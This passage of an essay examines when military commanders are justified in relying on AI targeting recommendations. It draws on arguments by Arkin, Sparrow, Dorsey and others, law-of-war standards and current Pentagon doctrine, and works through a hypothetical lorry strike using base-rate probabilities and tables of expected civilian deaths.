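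## When a commander is justified in relying on a recommendation

Commanders cannot personally establish who is in a car or a house, so they depend on analysts, pilots, lawyers and, increasingly, software. They have to know when they are justified in relying on the software.

Philosophers distinguish relying on a thing from trusting a person. A gunner relies on a rangefinder because it has given correct distances before. If it fails, he may be disappointed, but he has no reason to resent it. When he trusts an intelligence officer, he also expects her to care whether she is right, to say when she is unsure and to answer for her mistakes. He can ask her how she knows, and she can lose her job if she was careless.

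A tool's good record can justify relying on it, but only for the same task under the same conditions. A rangefinder still displays a number in fog, whereas an officer may notice that conditions have changed. So the people who tested the tool, those who keep its data current and whoever approved its use still have to take responsibility for it. That arrangement seems to have broken down before the Minab strike, when some staff reportedly relied on the software to catch old intelligence.

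### The argument for reliance

The roboticist Ronald Arkin gave the best-known version of the argument, about autonomous weapons. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he argued that robots might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot doesn't have to shoot first to protect itself, and it doesn't get frightened or angry. If such machines did reduce civilian deaths, he later wrote, using them could become a moral requirement. Applied to a commander with decision-support software, the argument runs like this:

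1. Commanders must minimise wrongful harm.
2. If a system errs less than the available alternative, ignoring it causes more wrongful harm.
3. This system errs less than the available alternative.
4. So the commander ought to use it.

Lewis and Ilachinski's proposed alerts for drone crews rest on similar reasoning, which is strong. If a commander left a working alert switched off because he disliked machines, and his crew then killed a family the alert would have revealed, his decision would be hard to justify.

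The first premise needs a limit, because a force could minimise the wrongful harm it does by never attacking anyone. The premise makes more sense as a rule for choosing how to carry out an attack that is otherwise justified. The commander still has to consider not attacking, and to take into account the harm an enemy might then do.

The second premise can fail when some errors kill more people than others. Suppose software picks the wrong target in 4 strikes out of 100 and analysts do so in 6. If the software's mistakes tend to hit crowded buildings and kill eight people each, while the analysts' kill three, the software causes 32 deaths and the analysts 18. More strikes could also cancel out a lower error rate.

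Whether the third premise is true depends on what the software is compared with. Suppose that in the same 100 cases, the software picks the wrong vehicle 5 times, an analyst with ten minutes does so 8 times, and the same analyst with an hour and a second drone pass does so twice. The software is more accurate than the analyst only when the analyst is rushed, so a commander could make the premise true just by setting a short deadline.

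Woodcock and Dorsey object to comparing AI with error-prone humans at all, because people and software produce the result together. They are right that the useful comparison is between a staff with the software and the same staff without it. But someone who accepts the argument for reliance can restate it in those terms, and a force could then test it.

No public test has shown that the third premise holds for identifying targets in a real campaign. In the 2024 figures for Maven, the analysts did better than the software. Arkin himself had in mind narrow missions, such as clearing buildings, and he supported a moratorium on autonomous weapons until they could meet the standard.

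### Who can fairly take the blame

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that using highly autonomous weapons would be wrong even if they were effective. In his example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered. Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be blamed for such deaths. He argues that no one can be in this case, because the programmers may have warned that the machine could act unpredictably, the commander didn't control its choice, and punishing a machine makes no sense.

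Sparrow's reasoning also applies to decision-support software if the person who approves a strike has little chance to assess it. An officer with 20 seconds and a name on a screen has the authority to stop the attack but almost no means of knowing that he should. He seems to be the person to blame because he approved the strike, but punishing him alone would be unfair, even though it would give the victims' families a culprit.

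Part of the blame arguably belongs to whoever gave the officer only 20 seconds. Wood and Rebera argue that software can take over the functions of a person's role but never the responsibility, which people must then divide among themselves. With Lavender, the people who set the threshold and accepted the short reviews had far more time to think than the officer did. This makes the responsibility gap much smaller than it is for Sparrow's aircraft.

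Finding these people can still be difficult. Suppose a developer writes in the manual that a detector does badly in snow, the purchasing office doesn't pass the manual on, a general orders three-minute reviews, and an analyst approves a fatal strike on a snow-covered tractor. Each contributed to the death and can blame someone else. Staffs that use no AI have the same problem, but software adds people and companies to the chain. Sparrow's objection is therefore a good reason to record who made each of these decisions, but it doesn't show that relying on a recommendation is always wrong.

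### A strike without a reason

Suppose a dead man's brother asks the commander why his forces attacked. If the commander answers, "The software gave him a high score, and it is usually right," he has explained why he uses the software but not what the man had done.

Wood and Rebera distinguish two kinds of opacity. Some systems are too large, or change too fast, for anyone to examine in practice. With others, nobody could trace how the input led to the output, even with plenty of time. *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a Human Rights Watch briefing for UN talks, adds more ordinary causes, such as secrecy, missing documents and poor training. A force could fix some of these without changing the software.

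Defenders of reliance can answer that human judgment is also opaque. An experienced analyst may recognise a launcher at a glance but struggle to explain how. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades because they could see that it worked, even though nobody yet understood how.

A commander can justifiably rely on a recommendation without knowing how the software produced it if there is another way to find a reason for the strike. If the software marks a vehicle, for example, an analyst can look at the image and see launch tubes. The tubes are then the reason for the strike, and how the network found them hardly matters. A rating of a person provides no such reason unless the file includes the calls and contacts behind it and someone has time to read them. Otherwise, the commander is attacking a man because of a resemblance that no one on the staff has examined. The comparison with aspirin, which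 doctors prescribed before anyone knew how it worked, doesn't justify relying on the rating alone, because doctors could see whether their patients recovered.

Wood and Rebera suggest that operators can get to know an opaque system much as a handler gets to know a working animal, by learning the small signs that it is near its limits. That seems plausible for a crew that uses one detector every day and sees its mistakes. But Wood and Rebera also note that developers may replace a model before anyone has finished reviewing it, and the companies behind Maven's detectors have retrained them overnight. A crew would have trouble learning the signs of a detector that changed every few weeks.

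### What a forecast leaves undecided

The proportionality rule requires commanders to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. In *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* (2026), Jessica Dorsey argues that relying too much on computer models can displace this weighing. If a program forecasts that an attack on a bridge will kill six civilians, a person still has to decide whether those deaths would be excessive given the bridge's military value at that point in the war. No formula can make that comparison. Forecasts also tend to omit harm that is harder to count, such as trauma or the loss of a family's livelihood.

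Dorsey traces the habit of counting back to the Vietnam War, when American officials scored villages on measures such as enemy presence and government control. The inputs were subjective and sometimes manipulated, and the scores missed much of what was happening. Later the US military set cut-off values for expected civilian deaths. A commander needed a superior's approval for any strike expected to exceed the cut-off. The values were meant to refer hard cases to superiors and did not define how much harm was lawful. Dorsey worries that a commander with a cut-off of ten may start to see nine deaths as acceptable, when the first duty is to look for a way to cause none. By 2018 the Pentagon had dropped the values from its doctrine.

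Numbers can also restrain people, as a lower cap on civilian deaths reportedly did for a time in Gaza. Without a forecast of civilian deaths, a commander could forget the family next door or persuade himself that every target is vital. Numbers are most harmful when officers treat them as permission to strike.

Dorsey accepts that software can inform the decision. She wants staffs to look for ways to avoid harm first and to weigh proportionality only for the harm that remains. She also warns that commanders may lose skills they no longer practise. One of her main examples is that doctors became worse at detecting cancer after using AI support, and we can only guess how far this applies to commanders. Her central point doesn't depend on this warning, because even a perfect forecast of six deaths wouldn't settle whether six was too many.

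### Character

Arkin counts a machine's lack of anger as an advantage. Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz dispute this in *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), an article on autonomous weapons. They argue that many atrocities were organised and unemotional. In their view, systematic killing makes people see their victims as items to process, which devalues those who die and weakens the moral restraint of those who kill. This harm would remain even if strikes involved fewer errors.

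The objection applies only in part to decision support, because a person remains involved. Still, Human Rights Watch cites an Israeli officer who reportedly said he added nothing beyond a rubber stamp when he reviewed Lavender's output. That is close to what Renic and Schwarz fear. But angry soldiers kill civilians too, and B., the Israeli officer who defended Lavender, preferred statistics for that reason. Armies also had target lists and quotas long before they had AI. The number of decisions probably matters more than whether a machine made the list, because an officer who approves 200 strikes a day can't think about the people they might kill the way one who approves two can.

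Wood and Rebera also care about character, but they reach a more permissive conclusion. They expect a well-trained person to see reasons for restraint that software would miss. For example, software might correctly identify an enemy soldier who is bathing. He may be a lawful target, but a decent person might hesitate to attack him.

By default, they would leave an opaque system switched off unless it clearly improves matters. The strongest case for turning it on is when the commander would otherwise be too overloaded to exercise sound judgement. In their example, an enemy is mobilising on the ground and in the air. The commander can manage the present threats but not a second front, and neither her colleagues nor more predictable software can take on enough of the work. She might then let an autonomous system intercept incoming missiles and drones, which is a narrow task with few civilians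 at risk.

One proposed check uses an imaginary scale from 100 to 0 for a commander's remaining capacity for judgement. If she has delegated tasks and doesn't end the day close to 0, she delegated too much. Taken literally, this is bad advice, because a commander near 0 couldn't respond well to a surprise attack at midnight, and exhausted people are poor judges of how exhausted they are. Relying on her own judgement until she is tired makes more sense as a default when nobody knows how well the software works. If good tests show that the software prevents mistakes, a rested commander has as much reason to use it as a tired one.

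### What the law expects of a reasonable commander

Lawyers judge a commander's decision by what a reasonable commander would have concluded in the same circumstances, using the information reasonably available at the time rather than hindsight. An honest belief isn't enough if it was unreasonable. In its 2003 judgment on the siege of Sarajevo, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonably well-informed person, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

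"Reasonable use" applies both to relying on software and to ignoring it. A commander is probably acting unreasonably if they rely on a detector in snow knowing that it has failed in snow, or if they ignore a working alert about a school when checking it would take two minutes.

The test also covers what a commander should have known. Woodcock and Dorsey cite a former US Defense Intelligence Agency analyst who spoke in a Sky documentary about the Minab strike. He said analysts were supposed to recheck developed targets every three to five years, but many records had gone unchecked for much longer and leaders accepted this. If he is right, the commanders were using a database that the people maintaining it knew was unreliable. Woodcock and Dorsey argue that relying on information known to be outdated is closer to recklessness than to a genuine accident. Proving what any one commander knew would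 still be difficult.

Since 2023, the Pentagon's law of war manual has directed commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise, which brings it closer to the First Additional Protocol's rule on doubt. Some doubt remains in almost every strike, so the rule can't forbid every attack where there is doubt. The law sets no percentage, and states and lawyers disagree about how much doubt is too much. It should also matter whether the doubt is easy to remove. If another look from the drone would settle the question, a reasonable commander would take it before striking.

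Lack of time is only a limited excuse for not checking a recommendation. Attackers must take "feasible" precautions, meaning those practicable in the circumstances. Human Rights Watch argues that a force can't choose a faster method of attack and then plead that it had no time to check. This argument seems right when the force created the time pressure itself, but much weaker when the enemy created it.

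Woodcock and Dorsey raise a further problem with a test based on what reasonable commanders do. If every headquarters starts approving targets in a minute, one minute may start to look reasonable. A court could guard against this by asking how long a proper check would have taken, rather than how long commanders usually spend.

### A lorry, a house and ten minutes

In a hypothetical case, a drone films a lorry on a farm lane, 40 metres from a family home. The software labels the lorry "rocket launcher, 92 percent". The staff expect the lorry to drive away within ten minutes, and the commander has missiles ready.

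The score is a good reason to look at the lorry. If the software is well calibrated for this camera, season and area, about 92 of every 100 vehicles with this score are launchers. If it isn't, the score could be as misleading as the one in the Air Force's missile test.

Even a score that was calibrated in testing can mislead where launchers are rarer. Suppose half of the vehicles in the test images were launchers. A score of 92 percent then appears 92 ÷ 8, or 11.5, times as often on launchers as on other vehicles. If only 5 percent of the vehicles in this valley are launchers, and the images are otherwise similar, the odds are:

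11.5 × 5 to 95 = 57.5 to 95

This works out at about 38 percent, so the lorry is more likely to be something else.

A second source can raise the probability again. Suppose radar has traced a recent rocket to this lane, and such a trace is 20 times as likely if the lorry is a launcher as if it is not. The odds become 1,150 to 95, a probability of about 92 percent. The staff must count the trace only once, so it adds nothing if they already used it to estimate how common launchers are on this lane.

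The commander still has to ask:

- Has an analyst looked at the video, preferably before seeing the score, and are those launch tubes or drainpipes?
- Has anyone tested this version of the software with this camera and in this weather?
- Is the launcher working and in enemy hands, or is it a wreck or a decoy?
- Who is in the house, and when did someone last check?
- Would a smaller missile or a different angle spare the house?
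- Where does the ten-minute limit come from?
- Can the crew still divert the missile if someone walks up the lane?

A rough calculation shows why the questions about the house and the weapon matter as much as the score. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that a family of five is at home. A large missile would kill everyone in the house one time in four, and a small one, one time in 50. Either would kill the two people in the lorry, who are civilians if the lorry isn't a launcher.

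| Expected civilian deaths | Large missile | Small missile |
|---|---|---|
| Lorry is a launcher with 92% probability | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| Lorry is a launcher with 38% probability | 1.99 | 1.30 |

Switching to the small missile removes about three-quarters of the expected deaths at 92 percent, but it helps much less at 38 percent, because most of the risk is then to the two people in the lorry. The commander can use the table to compare weapons, but not to decide whether 0.22 expected deaths is acceptable. At 38 percent he shouldn't reach that question, because he has no adequate basis for treating the lorry as a military target.

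The ten-minute limit may be there because the crew is raising launch tubes towards a town, in which case waiting may kill people there. It may also be there only because the staff expect the lorry to leave. They would then lose a convenient shot by waiting, but the drone could follow the lorry to an empty road, where the same missile would put no family at risk.

If the score is all the commander has, he shouldn't fire. If an analyst sees the launch tubes, the radar data match, fresh video suggests that the house is empty, and a small missile would be enough, firing is probably reasonable. The decision is hard when the launcher is about to fire at the town, children are playing in the yard, and only a large missile is in range. Reasonable commanders could disagree, and raising the score from 92 to 99 percent would hardly help them decide.

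A commander with ten minutes to decide whether to strike a lorry may run out of time before anyone has confirmed what it is. Letting it go might lead to deaths the next day. But if running out of time were enough to justify firing despite the doubt, any commander could avoid the duty to check by setting a shorter deadline.

### The conditions each side proposes

US policy currently permits commanders to rely on AI recommendations. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a June 2026 Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes an unpublished targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April. Under it, commanders are responsible for obeying the law of war whatever automated tools they use, and forces are to avoid relying too much on AI output without human oversight. The doctrine also calls for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them.

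The same doctrine envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Asked about this, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true if the doctrine describes the future and the official was describing the present. But a person who monitors the AI can't prevent a mistaken action simply by waiting, as a person who initiates the action can, and has to notice the mistake in time to stop it.

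A separate Pentagon policy on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A presidential memorandum in June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the policy, but it does not seem to have published a new version. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered work on a new command for autonomous warfare, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

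Human Rights Watch wants a moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. It would last until states had ensured, among other things, that the data are reliable and lawfully gathered, that people can understand and explain what the systems do, and that the pace leaves users enough time to think. The International Committee of the Red Cross took a middle position in papers issued between 2019 and 2024. It asked states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the others. For decision support, it asked that software support human judgement without replacing it.

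| Source | Rely on it now? | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| US doctrine, April 2026 | Yes | Commander stays responsible; human oversight |
| Red Cross, 2019–2024 | As an aid | Human control and judgement |
| Dorsey | As an aid | Time for legal deliberation; forecasts compared with actual harm |
| Wood and Rebera | Not by default | Clear benefit or a commander near overload; limits on time and place |
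| Arkin, on autonomous weapons | After testing | Performance at least as lawful as that of soldiers |
| Human Rights Watch | Not as the basis for targeting | Moratorium until its safeguards are in place |

Nobody listed in the table gives a maximum error rate or a minimum review time. A commander could spend 20 seconds on each target and claim to have provided "human oversight", and a critic could reject any neural network as insufficiently explainable. The main disagreement is over the burden of proof. The Pentagon uses the software while still working out the rules, whereas Human Rights Watch wants proof before the software is used because civilians suffer the consequences of testing it in war.

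How much proof a commander needs could reasonably depend on what the software is for. A false alert about a nearby school usually delays the crew by a few minutes, but if the software wrongly labels something a launcher, the crew may kill a farmer. A commander could sensibly heed the alert after modest testing and still refuse to fire on the label without other evidence. Human Rights Watch doesn't say whether its moratorium would cover software that can only stop a strike. It would be a pity if it did, since a false alert is unlikely to kill anyone unless the delay itself is dangerous.
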